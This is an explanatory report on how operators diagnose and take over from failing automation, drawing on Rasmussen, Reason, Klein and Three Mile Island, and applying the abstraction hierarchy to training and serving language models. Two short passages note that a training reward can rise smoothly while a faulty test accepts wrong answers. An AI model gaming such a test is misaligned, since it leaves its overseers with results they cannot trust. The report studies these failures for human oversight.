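# The understanding people need to take over when automation fails

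## Automation, supervision and takeover

Automation is machinery or software that does work a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading, and a control system keeps a chemical reactor at its set temperature. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, now write and run software. A person is still responsible for each of these systems while it runs, such as a pilot, a plant controller, an on-call engineer or an AI researcher. Engineers call this person the operator. Despite the name, the operator of a well-automated system does very little by hand on most days.

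The operator's remaining work is mostly supervision. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, compare the operator to a manager whose staff turn general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. With a computer in place of the staff, the operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result, then repeats the cycle. These steps happen at different speeds. An operator who is monitoring may slightly adjust a setting every few minutes, but revises the overall plan only after long experience. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists diagnosing as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The distinction is useful because people can intervene without a diagnosis, or diagnose a fault they have no way to correct.

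No one can follow every event in a large system at once, and the operator supervising it sees and acts through the computer. The operator therefore knows little about a developing fault beyond what the displays and alarms happen to show.

### Foreseen and novel failures

Designers can prepare for failures they anticipate. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how extreme abnormalities in a nuclear power plant electronically trigger the main safeguards, which insert boron rods into the reactor and pump in coolant at high pressure without a decision from the control room. People have written procedures for the follow-up actions and for less threatening failures, which they manage entirely themselves. Under guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, operators verify that the automatic systems have worked, use a fixed line of reasoning to choose the right emergency procedure, and follow it until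 the plant reaches a lasting safe state or experts step in.

A novel failure is one that designers did not foresee and for which operators have no procedure. It can arise from ordinary faults. Two familiar faults can occur together and hide each other's symptoms, or a broken sensor can give a reading that looks normal. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators considered several procedures, looking for one that covered what they were seeing. "It has not been written, in fact," one of them told Congress, in testimony that the Danish engineer Rasmussen quoted in a 1983 paper on human performance.

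Designers leave such failures to people partly by default, because nobody can write a rule for a condition that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Rasmussen gave the need to cope with "badly structured and probably unforeseen states of affairs" as one reason why highly automated systems still depend on human staff. There was also a more positive case for relying on people. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that human supervisors did far better in non-routine circumstances than any computer-based optimal controller, partly because engineers could not express the system's goals and behaviour as equations for those circumstances. That belief concerned mathematical control programs, so it does not settle how people compare with AI systems that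 can read logs and test explanations.

After an unexpected failure, engineers usually write a procedure or add an automatic response, so the next failure of that kind is a foreseen one. As more responses are automated, novel failures make up a larger share of those left to the operators. Suppose a plant has 100 failures a year, 95 of them foreseen, and its designers automate the response to 90 of those. The operators now deal with ten failures a year instead of 100, but half of the ten are novel, up from one in twenty, and the routine failures that used to keep the operators in practice have mostly gone.

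### The steps of a takeover

A takeover is the operator's move from supervising automation to diagnosing its failure and deciding what to do. When the failure is novel, the operator has to:

1. detect the trouble, through an alarm, a drifting reading or a user's complaint;
2. recognise that no procedure fits;
3. stabilise the system, which means stopping the harm or restoring a safe state;
4. diagnose the failure, which means finding what has gone wrong well enough to choose an effective response;
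5. plan that response, including its likely side effects;
6. act, by hand or by giving the automation new instructions;
7. check that the response has worked and has not moved the trouble somewhere else.

Real takeovers seldom follow the list in order. An operator may stabilise the system before realising that the failure is new, and a check that gives a bad result sends everybody back to diagnosis. Operators can easily skip the step of recognising that no procedure fits, because searching for the right one feels like progress. The Three Mile Island crew were still searching for a procedure when none fitted.

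Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, list several features of plants and other complex workplaces that make the later steps hard. Many processes respond slowly, so an operator may wait a long time to learn whether an action helped. The subsystems depend closely on one another, which makes it difficult to trace a fault or predict everything that a correction will disturb. The readings are uncertain, and the same set of readings can fit more than one state of the plant. Because a wrong action may be catastrophic, the operator often cannot rely on trial and error. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that operators facing a fault must work out a response from a conceptual understanding of the system, since their normal control procedures no longer apply.

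### Stabilising and diagnosing

A person can stabilise a system without knowing exactly what has failed, but they need a rough guess about the kind of problem. If water is coming through a kitchen ceiling because a pipe has split, turning off the main valve stops the flow within a minute or two, whichever pipe it is. The house then has no running water until somebody diagnoses the fault by finding the split joint behind the bathroom wall. Turning off the valve doesn't help if the water is rain coming in through a broken roof.

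Engineers who run large computer services follow the same order. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, advises them to resist the instinct to look for the root cause of a major outage straight away and first make the system work as well as it can. They might send traffic to healthy machines, refuse some of it, or switch off parts of the service. If a fault may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system can be better than letting it run. Engineers should still save logs and other evidence, because stabilising the system may destroy what they need for the diagnosis. The chapter borrows the principle from aviation, where novice pilots learn to fly the aircraft first and troubleshoot second. A crew in flight cannot shut the system down as a householder can by closing the main valve. They must keep a damaged aircraft flying while they work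 out what is wrong with it.

People can sometimes stabilise a failing system before they fully understand the failure. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026) quotes an engineer whose team ended a software outage before finding its true cause. Their stopgap made the software choose local network addresses at random instead of always using the same one, which made more addresses and ports available for connections. The engineer called the fix "insane", and the team removed it once they had repaired the underlying fault. But to think of the stopgap, they had to know that connections were running short of addresses and ports, so they had already partly diagnosed the problem.

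The nuclear industry has tried to write this kind of response down in advance. After Three Mile Island it adopted symptom-based procedures, which guide crews in restoring the plant's safety functions based on instrument readings, without first identifying the event. Massaiu notes that these procedures reduce the effort of identifying a disturbance, but that human-factors specialists still find them mentally demanding because crews must judge whether the conditions for entering a procedure hold and keep track of where they are in it. So a crew can have a partial procedure for a failure's symptoms even when the cause is new. How often that is enough depends on whether the system has a safe state that people can reach by a known route.

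### Training and serving an AI model

The same distinctions apply to the systems that produce and run AI models. A large language model is a program that predicts text. Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026) explains that the program's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers called parameters, or weights. A long computation called a training run adjusts these numbers automatically.

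Most of this training uses a vast collection of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, a number that measures the error. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the usual loss is −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The software then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss over a batch of text, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of processors that must stay synchronized.

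Aalto University's *Summary* of its course on language models divides training into pre-training, which teaches general patterns from massive amounts of text, and fine-tuning, which adapts the model with smaller, more specific data. Some of the later training uses a reward, a score for a whole answer or a completed task. In one common method, people compare answers, engineers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that this reward model scores highly. According to the course, preferred answers are not necessarily correct. For programming tasks, the reward may come from an automatic test. Researchers who supervise a run watch curves of loss and reward, but these may not reveal trouble. The reward can rise smoothly even when the test is faulty, because a healthy-looking curve shows only that the training software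 is improving the number it was built to improve.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and anything else needed to resume training from that point. If a run crashes or its loss suddenly climbs, researchers can restart from an earlier checkpoint. This may stabilise the run without anyone diagnosing the problem. Restarting may be enough if the cause was a passing hardware fault, but a bug in the code will probably disrupt the run again.

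Deployment puts a finished model to use. Serving is the work of running it on many machines and answering users' requests. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during serving, but other software divides the model among processors, sends each request to a machine, and selects the words of the answer from the model's probabilities. A fault in that software can make a sound model give bad answers, and users cannot tell this apart from a fault in the model because they see only the answers.

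AI agents now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the other work of building new models. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes engineers who direct and review code they would once have typed themselves. When a system built like this fails in a way nobody foresaw, the person who takes over may not have written any of the code that broke.

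### The argument in four premises

The concern about takeover, in AI development as in older industries, rests on an argument with four premises.

1. A novel failure calls for knowledge-based reasoning: with no stored procedure to apply, the operator must work out what to do from a goal and an understanding of the system.
2. Knowledge-based reasoning needs a system model, meaning a person's internal picture of what the system's parts do, how they affect each other and why they are there. (A system model is in somebody's head, and has nothing to do with an AI model, which is a program.)
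3. People build a system model, and keep it, by using it.
4. Supervising automation removes much of that use.

If all four are true, automation weakens the ability operators need to handle its novel failures, and this effect is strongest where automation works best, because operators have the least to do there.

Each premise can be disputed. Symptom-based procedures give some reason to doubt premise 1, because where a crew can always reach a safe state without knowing the cause, specialists with more time can do the reasoning later. Premise 2 may be a matter of degree. Google's engineers hold that a person can investigate a fault with a general method and no particular knowledge of the system, but they usually find this slower and less effective than knowing how the system should work. That supports the premise but does not show how deep the knowledge has to be. Premise 3, a claim about learning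 and memory, would be false if good diagrams or classroom teaching could replace using the system.

Whether Premise 4 holds depends on the job. An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice in thinking about the plant, while one who watches a quiet screen gets almost none. Engineers who review an agent's code practice using their mental model of the system if they read a change closely enough to predict how it might fail, but not if they approve it because the tests pass.

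The argument also depends on the assumptions that a person must take over and has time to do so, but neither is always true. A reactor can need a response within seconds, before anyone could reason about the problem, and an AI system may come to diagnose some novel failures better than its supervisors. The operator would still have to decide whether to believe the AI's diagnosis, and it is an open question how much of a system model that decision requires.

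## Three levels of control: skills, rules and knowledge

The claim that a novel failure calls for knowledge-based reasoning comes from a framework that Rasmussen published in 1983. Engineers at the time often described operators with equations from control theory. These worked well for a person keeping an aircraft on course, but were of little use for describing how a person puzzles over a strange reading. Rasmussen sorted human performance into three levels to help designers predict which kind of thinking a display would prompt. A driver, for example, keeps a car in its lane by skill, brakes at a red light by rule, and uses knowledge to find a way around a flooded road.

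Skill-based behaviour is practised action that runs without conscious control, such as riding a bicycle or writing by hand. An intention starts it, and the senses then supply continuous information about position and movement. In fast actions, people can't correct each error as it happens, because their senses are too slow. Instead, they produce a whole pattern of movement from an internal picture of how their body and surroundings will behave, and use what they see mainly to keep that picture up to date. Rasmussen cites an experiment in which people followed a target that swung back and forth. When its speed reached somewhere between one swing every two seconds and one swing a second, they stopped correcting errors and began to generate the rhythm themselves. People acting at this level usually cannot explain how they do it.

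Rule-based behaviour means recognising a familiar situation and applying the stored procedure that goes with it. The procedure may come from experience, a colleague, a manual, or a problem the person once solved. Often the person has no explicit goal in mind, because the situation brings the rule to mind. They can usually state the rule, and they keep it because it has worked before, but they may not know why it works.

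Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person sets an explicit goal, thinks of possible plans and tests them against it, either by trying them out or by using a model of the system to predict their effects. This is slow and tiring. People can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once, so they must work through interconnected causes one step at a time. Rasmussen observed that people prefer long sequences of simple steps and seldom turn back partway to try another line of reasoning.

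### Signals, signs and symbols

Each level uses a different kind of information. Rasmussen called the three kinds signals, signs and symbols, and showed that a single instrument can supply all of them. His example is a meter that measures the flow through a pipe with a valve in it.

An operator holding the flow at a set value watches the needle and adjusts the valve whenever the needle drifts from the mark. The needle is then a signal, a continuous quantity that guides the operator's movements and has no further meaning for them.

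The needle becomes a sign when its position triggers a stored rule. If the valve is open and the needle is away from its usual position, the operator adjusts the flow. If the valve is closed and the needle isn't at zero, the operator recalibrates the meter.

Suppose the operator has recalibrated the meter and the needle still shows some flow with the valve closed. The operator has no more rules to apply and must read the needle as a symbol, which stands for a property of the system, here the amount of fluid passing the meter. That fluid has to go somewhere. If the meter is upstream of the valve, the fluid may be leaking out between the two, or the valve may not have shut completely. The operator can check for a leak by looking for a wet floor, and can check the valve by looking for flow further down the pipe.

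Signs cannot support this kind of reasoning because they link a reading to an action by convention and leave out how the parts of the system affect each other. The rule about recalibrating the meter, for example, doesn't describe where fluid goes. An operator who knows only such rules can choose among them or modify them, but cannot use them to work out a new rule or predict how the pipe will behave with a hole in it.

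Whether a reading is a signal, a sign or a symbol depends on what the person expects and intends, not on what it looks like. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) gives a software service's error logs as an example of symbols, because they take much more work to interpret than a spike on a graph of error rates. An unfamiliar message does take that work, but an engineer who restarts the server every time a certain message appears is treating the message as a sign. Similarly, a researcher who sees the loss jump during a training run may follow a rule and return to an earlier checkpoint. If the loss jumps again at the same point, the researcher has to think about what the curve measures and what could be causing the jump.

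### The gauge at Three Mile Island

Rasmussen illustrated the difference between signs and symbols with the accident at Three Mile Island. In that type of reactor, pumps push water past the hot fuel under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

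On 28 March 1979 a relief valve on the pressurizer stuck open, and the reactor began to lose water through it. The pressure dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer rose, partly because the water elsewhere in the system was heating up and expanding. Later, some of that water boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer.

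The operators had learned to keep the level within limits, and they worried that the system was "going solid", that is, filling completely with water and losing its cushion of steam. They cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the fuel was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the fuel would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

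Edward Frederick, one of the control room operators, told Congress that he had been "interpreting the gage based on the emergency procedure". That procedure was written for the accidents that designers anticipated, in which a high level meant too much water. In Rasmussen's terms, Frederick had read the level as a sign. Reading it as a symbol would have raised the question of why the pressure had fallen if the system held too much water.

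Rasmussen took the crew's continued search for the right procedure as evidence of how hard it is to stop looking for a rule that does not exist. People have good reason to keep looking, because there has nearly always been a rule before. The readings also look just as they did when the rules still applied, so operators cannot tell from the panel when to start reasoning. The British psychologist James Reason adds that people prefer to save effort. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes them as "furious pattern matchers" who favour quick, automatic thinking even when a problem demands the slow kind.

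A clear rule about leaving the emergency pumps on would probably have been enough to save the reactor, even without deep reasoning. *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that the procedures that applied to the accident were very confusing and could lead operators to do what the crew did. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor's steam system, had also noticed operators wrongly turning off the emergency cooling in an earlier, similar accident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he urged that operators receive clear instructions about this, but they got no new ones. So although the failure was new to the people in the control room, some people in the industry already knew about it.

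The Commission still wanted operators to understand their plants thoroughly. Designers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, which need a response so fast that it must be automatic. Combinations of small faults are much more common and develop more slowly, so their outcome may depend on what people do. The Commission found that even the senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to handle such confusing events.

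### The decision ladder

Rasmussen had earlier studied power station workers by asking them to talk aloud as they worked. According to *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010), the workers said very little about how they reached their conclusions. They mostly stated what they knew about the plant or what they were about to do, and rarely mentioned alternatives. They revealed much of their reasoning only when a task was unfamiliar.

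Rasmussen represented both kinds of work in a diagram called the decision ladder. It shows the mental activities that lead from an alert to an action, and the state of knowledge each one produces. Going up the left side, the operator notices the alert, observes the readings and identifies the state of the system. At the top, the operator predicts the consequences, weighs the options against the system's goals and chooses a target state. Coming down the right side, the operator selects tasks and resources, plans a procedure and carries it out.

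Suppose an alarm shows that a machine is running hot. An operator who follows the whole ladder might:

- read the temperature and the flow of cooling water;
- work out that too little water is reaching the machine;
- predict that the machine will overheat in 20 minutes;
- decide that protecting it matters more than keeping up production;
- choose a lower output as the target;
- plan how to reduce the output safely.

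An operator who has often seen this alarm takes a rule-based shortcut across the middle of the ladder, going straight from the readings to cleaning a clogged filter. An operator with a practised reflex goes directly from the alert to the action. Experts can also start partway up the ladder or move through it in reverse.

These shortcuts make experts fast but can mislead them in a novel failure. If the machine is short of water because a pipe has cracked, the operator who cleans the filter has skipped the step that might have revealed the crack. The operator can still recover by noticing that the temperature has not fallen and asking why. Rasmussen regarded this checking as a separate, knowledge-based activity that goes on while the operator follows the rule.

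### Errors at each level

In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason classifies errors using Rasmussen's three levels. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, when the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly or forgets part of it. Mistakes occur at the two higher levels, when the person does what they intended but the plan is inadequate. Mistakes are harder to detect, because the person is watching for departures from the plan and there are none.

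Many slips happen when a strong habit takes over. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. He told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker.

In Reason's scheme, people make rule-based mistakes by misapplying a good rule, applying a bad rule, or failing to apply a good one. A doctor who diagnoses a child's meningitis as flu during a flu epidemic, for example, has misapplied a good rule. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces Reason's list of reasons why people misapply good rules. The list includes the first exception to a rule that has always worked, the strength a rule gains from past success, and countersigns, which are indications that the rule does not apply.

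The Three Mile Island crew's decision to cut the flow fits this description. Controlling the pressurizer level was normally a good rule, but the falling pressure was a countersign. People facing a novel failure can therefore begin by making a rule-based mistake, before they realize that they need to reason about the situation.

Knowledge-based mistakes occur when people do start reasoning. Reason's *Human Error* (1990) describes how people attend to the wrong features of a problem, lose track of parts they cannot hold in mind, and look for evidence that supports their first idea. Some jump from one issue to the next without settling any of them, which Reason calls thematic vagabonding. Others fixate on one small, manageable detail, which he calls encysting. Reason considers these situations highly error-prone and says that people usually reach an answer only by trial and error. A novel failure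 may therefore require the level of thinking at which people are least reliable, and trial and error can be too dangerous in a plant.

The boundary between the two kinds of mistake is not always clear. Reason gives the example of a junior doctor who prescribes a normal dose of an antibiotic because he does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted one. Reason counts this as a knowledge-based mistake, but the doctor may not have realised that the case was unusual and may have just applied the ordinary rule for the drug. An investigator would have to know what the doctor was thinking to classify the error.

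### Recognition-primed decisions

Research suggests that experts rely on familiar patterns even in unusual emergencies. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult or unusual incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. In 127 of these, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and known what to do. The officers compared options in only 18 cases and had to invent options in the other 11.

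Klein and colleagues called the usual pattern a recognition-primed decision. An expert who recognises a situation as typical also knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the usual response and looks for problems. If the response seems likely to work, they go ahead. Otherwise, they adjust it or consider another option. They consider options one at a time and stop at the first that seems good enough.

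The interviews are imperfect evidence because officers were recalling events from months or years before, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that an officer could have chosen. The researchers also did not formally measure whether different people would classify the decisions the same way.

Naikar classifies recognition-primed decisions as mainly rule-based, but one of the rescues shows how much reasoning they can include. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander first considered the standard harness, but he imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second device for similar reasons. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. All this took less than a minute. He considered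 the options one at a time, as Klein's model predicts, but he also tested each plan against a goal by imagining its effects, which is how Rasmussen defined knowledge-based behaviour. He did not foresee that a belt made to fit firefighters in thick coats would be too loose for a slender woman, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below.

The two accounts still differ on what to expect in a novel failure. Rasmussen's framework implies that stored rules will not cover it, and that people who do well will work through more of the decision ladder instead of taking shortcuts. On Klein's account, an experienced person will usually recognise either a familiar part of the problem or a mismatch with what should be happening, and can act on that. The disagreement is partly one of degree. Rasmussen said that his levels interact and are not alternatives, and Klein accepts that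 people need analysis when a task is unfamiliar and they have time for it. The interaction between levels also makes Rasmussen's framework hard to refute, since almost any performance can count as a mixture of them.

One of the fires supports Klein's view that experts can act on a mismatch. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot but strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everybody out because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they had in other fires. The main fire was in the basement, and within a minute of his order the floor collapsed.

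Decisions at an oil pumping station fire that lasted almost a week were closer to what Rasmussen would expect. The fire was beyond the local firefighters' experience, and they compared or invented options at 12 of 22 decision points, versus 17 of 134 for the officers at all the other incidents. Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the difference, since these firefighters also had more time and made many of their decisions in groups.

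*Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control* (Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens, 2015) tested this more directly. The researchers gave 15 experienced staff at a European airline an invented winter storm that would severely disrupt the flight schedule. The airline had faced nothing comparable in ten years. The participants thought aloud as they planned a response, and the researchers mapped their statements onto a version of the decision ladder. They counted a move around the outside of the ladder as knowledge-based and any shortcut as rule-based. Two expert controllers then ranked the plans.

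Shortcuts made up 69% of the moves, and people who made more knowledge-based moves tended to produce worse plans. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Richters and colleagues had expected the reverse. They favor the explanation that the best controllers broke the strange problem into familiar ones, such as late departures and crews running out of working hours, and adapted solutions they already knew.

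This is evidence against a simple rule that unfamiliar problems require step-by-step analysis. But with only 15 people, the correlation is barely statistically significant, and it does not show that the reasoning made the plans worse. Weaker controllers may have reasoned more because they recognised less of the situation. The count is also a poor measure of how well anyone understood the schedule, because a very good model of the system can let a person take a shortcut. And the controllers knew that the storm was causing the trouble and that they would have to delay or cancel flights, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island did not know what was wrong.

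Recognition can be enough when a new problem consists of familiar parts or when people can retreat to safety as soon as something feels wrong. Both depend on knowing what normally goes together, which the officer in the burning house had learned from many earlier fires. The crew at Three Mile Island also had mismatched readings, with the pressure falling while the water level rose, but they did not understand what these meant. Serious leaks are so rare that most reactor operators will never see one at work. To recognise a leak from those two readings, they need to know how pressure, temperature and water level affect each other.

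## The abstraction hierarchy: what a deep system model contains

Besides knowing how the readings were related, the crew at Three Mile Island needed to know what the water and the relief valve were for. Rasmussen sorted this kind of knowledge into five levels, which he called the abstraction hierarchy. The levels came from records of what plant operators and computer repair technicians said as they worked. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, describe them for industrial plants. In a nuclear power plant they look roughly like this:

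- Functional purpose is what the system is for. The plant produces electricity without harming anyone.
- Abstract function is the set of flows and balances that the purpose depends on, whatever the equipment. The cooling water must carry heat away as fast as the fuel produces it, and the system must not lose more water than it takes in.
- Generalised functions are the standard jobs that maintain those balances, such as pumping, heat transfer and pressure control.
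- Physical functions are what particular pieces of equipment do. The relief valve lets out steam when the pressure is too high.
- Physical form is the equipment's location, size, shape and material. The relief valve sits at the top of the pressurizer, and its opening has a certain width.

Each level provides the means for the level above it. A person who asks how the plant controls pressure moves down to the relief valve and the pressurizer's heaters. Asking why the plant needs pressure control leads up to the balance of heat, because the water must stay liquid to cool the fuel properly.

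These links branch in both directions. A car can turn stored energy into motion with either an electric motor or a combustion engine, as *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (Lorin, 2022) points out. One part can also serve several purposes. The water in a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island cools the fuel and also slows down neutrons, which keeps the nuclear reaction going. An operator who changes something for one purpose can therefore disrupt another. Branching also means that when one part fails, a different part may be able to do its job.

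Moving up the hierarchy removes physical detail but also adds information. A complete drawing of every pipe and valve would not include the requirement that heat leave as fast as the fuel produces it. Rasmussen and Lind explain that each higher level adds principles, derived from the system's purpose, about how the parts below should work together. The higher levels also need different data. An instrument can measure a flow of water directly, but somebody has to calculate a flow of energy from several measurements.

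### Reasons run down and causes run up

The reasons a system should work in a certain way come from its purpose. The plant must remove heat, which requires water under pressure. To control that pressure, the relief valve must open when the pressure is high and close again when it falls. The causes of a malfunction start with the physical parts. The valve sticks open, pressure control fails, the system loses water and the fuel overheats. Rasmussen and Lind credit this distinction between reasons and causes to the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

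The difference arises because parts do not fail for a purpose, so knowing why a plant has a relief valve does not explain what caused the valve to stick. But the physical facts alone cannot show that anything is wrong. An open relief valve is working correctly when the pressure is high and is faulty when the pressure is low, and it may look exactly the same in both cases. To recognise the fault, an operator has to know whether the valve should be open at that moment.

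To diagnose a disturbance, the operator therefore has to reason in both directions, working down from the plant's purpose to how it should be functioning and up from the state of its parts to how it is actually functioning. The difference between the two is what the operator has to correct. Someone who knows only the purpose can see that the plant is failing but not what to repair, while someone who knows only the parts may find a dozen in an unusual state and be unable to tell which of them matter.

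Rasmussen and Lind recommend starting at the top of the hierarchy. The operator first judges the consequences for safety and production and decides whether to put the plant into a safer state. The operator then looks for other equipment that could take over the lost function, and only after that searches for the faulty part. This order puts stabilisation before diagnosis and narrows the search, because each step down leaves fewer parts to consider. Rasmussen and Lind compare the rest of the work to design, because the operator chooses a means of restoring the function and then checks the levels above for side effects.

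### Parts lists and procedure manuals

A parts list can also have levels, dividing a plant into subsystems, the subsystems into machines, and the machines into nuts and bolts. Rasmussen and Lind call this aggregation and treat it as a separate dimension from abstraction. Going down a parts list shows smaller pieces of the same kind of thing, whereas going down the abstraction hierarchy changes the kind of description, for example from a balance of heat to a pump. A person could therefore memorise the entire parts list without learning why any part is there. In practice the two dimensions tend to go together, because people usually think about the purposes of the whole plant and the physical form of single components.

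A procedure manual gives the reader mainly steps, though careful reasoning about the plant may have gone into them. Obolonkova's (2025) master's thesis, *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, compares this kind of description to turn-by-turn directions and the abstraction hierarchy to a map. Directions are quicker to follow, but a driver who finds the road closed needs the map. The driver still has to choose a route, and reading the map takes time that an operator may not have.

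### An illustration: an unexplained rise in loss

In an example invented for this report, researchers are training a language model on ten processors. (A real run would use thousands.) The loss holds steady at 2.0, then jumps to 2.3. They restart from an earlier checkpoint, but the loss jumps again at the same point, so a temporary hardware fault is unlikely.

| Level | The training system | Question about the rise in loss |
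|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Produce a model that predicts unfamiliar text well | Is the model getting worse at this? |
| Abstract function | Information about prediction errors flows from the text to the parameters, and every token counts equally | Does every token still count equally? |
| Generalised functions | Load text, predict tokens, compute the loss, combine the processors' results, adjust the parameters | Which step could change how much a token counts? |
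| Physical functions | Particular programs and processors carry out each step | What does the program that combines the results receive, and what does it do with it? |
| Physical form | Source code, settings, data files, machines and cables | What is different about the files or the code? |

A researcher starts at the top of the hierarchy by testing the model on text kept out of the training data. Just after the jump, the model predicts this text about as well as before, but its predictions slowly get worse as training continues. The researcher pauses the run, which prevents further damage.

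The curves on the screen don't show how much each token counts toward the loss. The researcher calculates the average loss for the first batch after the jump, counting every token equally, and gets 2.0, not 2.3. The model's predictions haven't got worse, so the fault is probably in a step that combines the token losses into a single number.

Each processor correctly computes the average loss on its own tokens, and another program correctly averages the ten results. But nine of the processors have 1,000 tokens each, while the tenth has only ten, and the rest of its space is filler that the software ignores. The researcher looks at the data files and finds that the run has just reached a new set, in which each row holds one short message, whereas every row in the older files was full of text.

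The researcher now has a possible cause and works back up to see whether it explains everything. The short message is hard to predict because it gives the model so little to go on, and its average loss is 5.0. Averaging the ten processors equally gives

(9 × 2.0 + 5.0) / 10 = 2.3,

which matches the curve. Averaging over all the tokens gives

(9,000 × 2.0 + 10 × 5.0) / 9,010 ≈ 2.0.

The software uses the same equal averaging to adjust the parameters. Ten tokens in the short message share the weight that 1,000 share on the other processors, so each has 100 times as much influence as a token anywhere else. Over many batches, this pushes the model towards short messages at the expense of other text, which would explain the slow decline on the test. If the calculation had given 2.1, the researcher would have had to look for a second fault.

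The files are valid and both programs do what their code specifies, so a check of each part would probably find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when someone compares the system's behaviour with the principle that every token should count equally. Even someone who knew that principle would have had to search the lower levels to find the new files.

The researcher can repair the fault at more than one level. The software could weight each processor's result by its number of tokens, or somebody could repack the files so that every row is full. After repacking, the model might learn to predict one message from the unrelated message before it, so the researcher would have to check how the software separates messages before choosing that repair.

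### How well the levels fit software

Lorin applied all five levels to a real system that moves new versions of software through a series of tests and into use. Its functional purpose is to release software in the order the owner specified. The bottom level contains its source files, its packaged programs and the groups of machines they run on. Lorin observes that engineers think about what such a system does while it is working, and about how it works when it fails. When an alert shows a sudden drop in the system's activity, Lorin first asks whether somebody has deployed a code change. This starts the diagnosis at the bottom level, contrary to Rasmussen and Lind's advice, but it is a sensible shortcut for a team that knows how often new code causes trouble.

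The middle levels are harder to define. Lorin's abstract functions include control loops, which repeatedly check whether a version is ready to move on, but Rasmussen and Lind list control loops under generalised functions. In a power plant, the laws of physics help settle what belongs at the abstract level, because mass and energy must balance. Software has few such laws. The principle in the training example, that every token counts equally, was a choice, and researchers could have had good reasons to choose differently.

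In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, Rasmussen (1985) distinguished causal systems from intentional ones. People can predict a causal system, such as a boiler, from the laws of nature. To predict an intentional system, such as a university, they rely mostly on knowing what its members want and which rules they follow. A training system is a mixture of the two. Its processors overheat for physical reasons, but much of what its software does depends on what somebody wanted.

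The idea that malfunctions start at the bottom of the hierarchy also fits software less well, because code does not wear out and the mistake may be in the design. If researchers reward a model for passing a test that accepts wrong answers, the mismatch is between the top two levels, and someone looking for a faulty component would miss it.

Even experienced analysts build different hierarchies for similar systems. *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004) compares two independently developed models of military command and control. The models shared many basic purposes and constraints but differed in how they treated sensors, how far they joined everything into a single model, and how they represented some of the abstract constraints. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* reports much the same differences between models of two similar naval combat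 vessels. Some analysts also use three or four levels instead of five.

These disagreements would be serious if the hierarchy were meant to be the one correct description of a system. They matter less in diagnosis, because a person can ask how and why without deciding which level a control loop belongs to. The disagreement about abstract functions is more worrying, because abstract functions are the principles an operator needs to see a fault when every part is working.

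### Applications to AI

Researchers have recently applied the hierarchy to systems that contain AI. In a thesis, Obolonkova built one around BERT, a language model trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The bottom of the hierarchy contains data such as the number of men and women in each occupation. The middle contains calculations that compare the model's accuracy for men and women and estimate which words influenced a prediction. The top levels contain the aims of fairness and transparency. The hierarchy could help a recruiter trace an unfair result to unbalanced data, but Obolonkova treated BERT itself as a black box and noted that the hidden layers of AI systems can obscure the reasons for their decisions.

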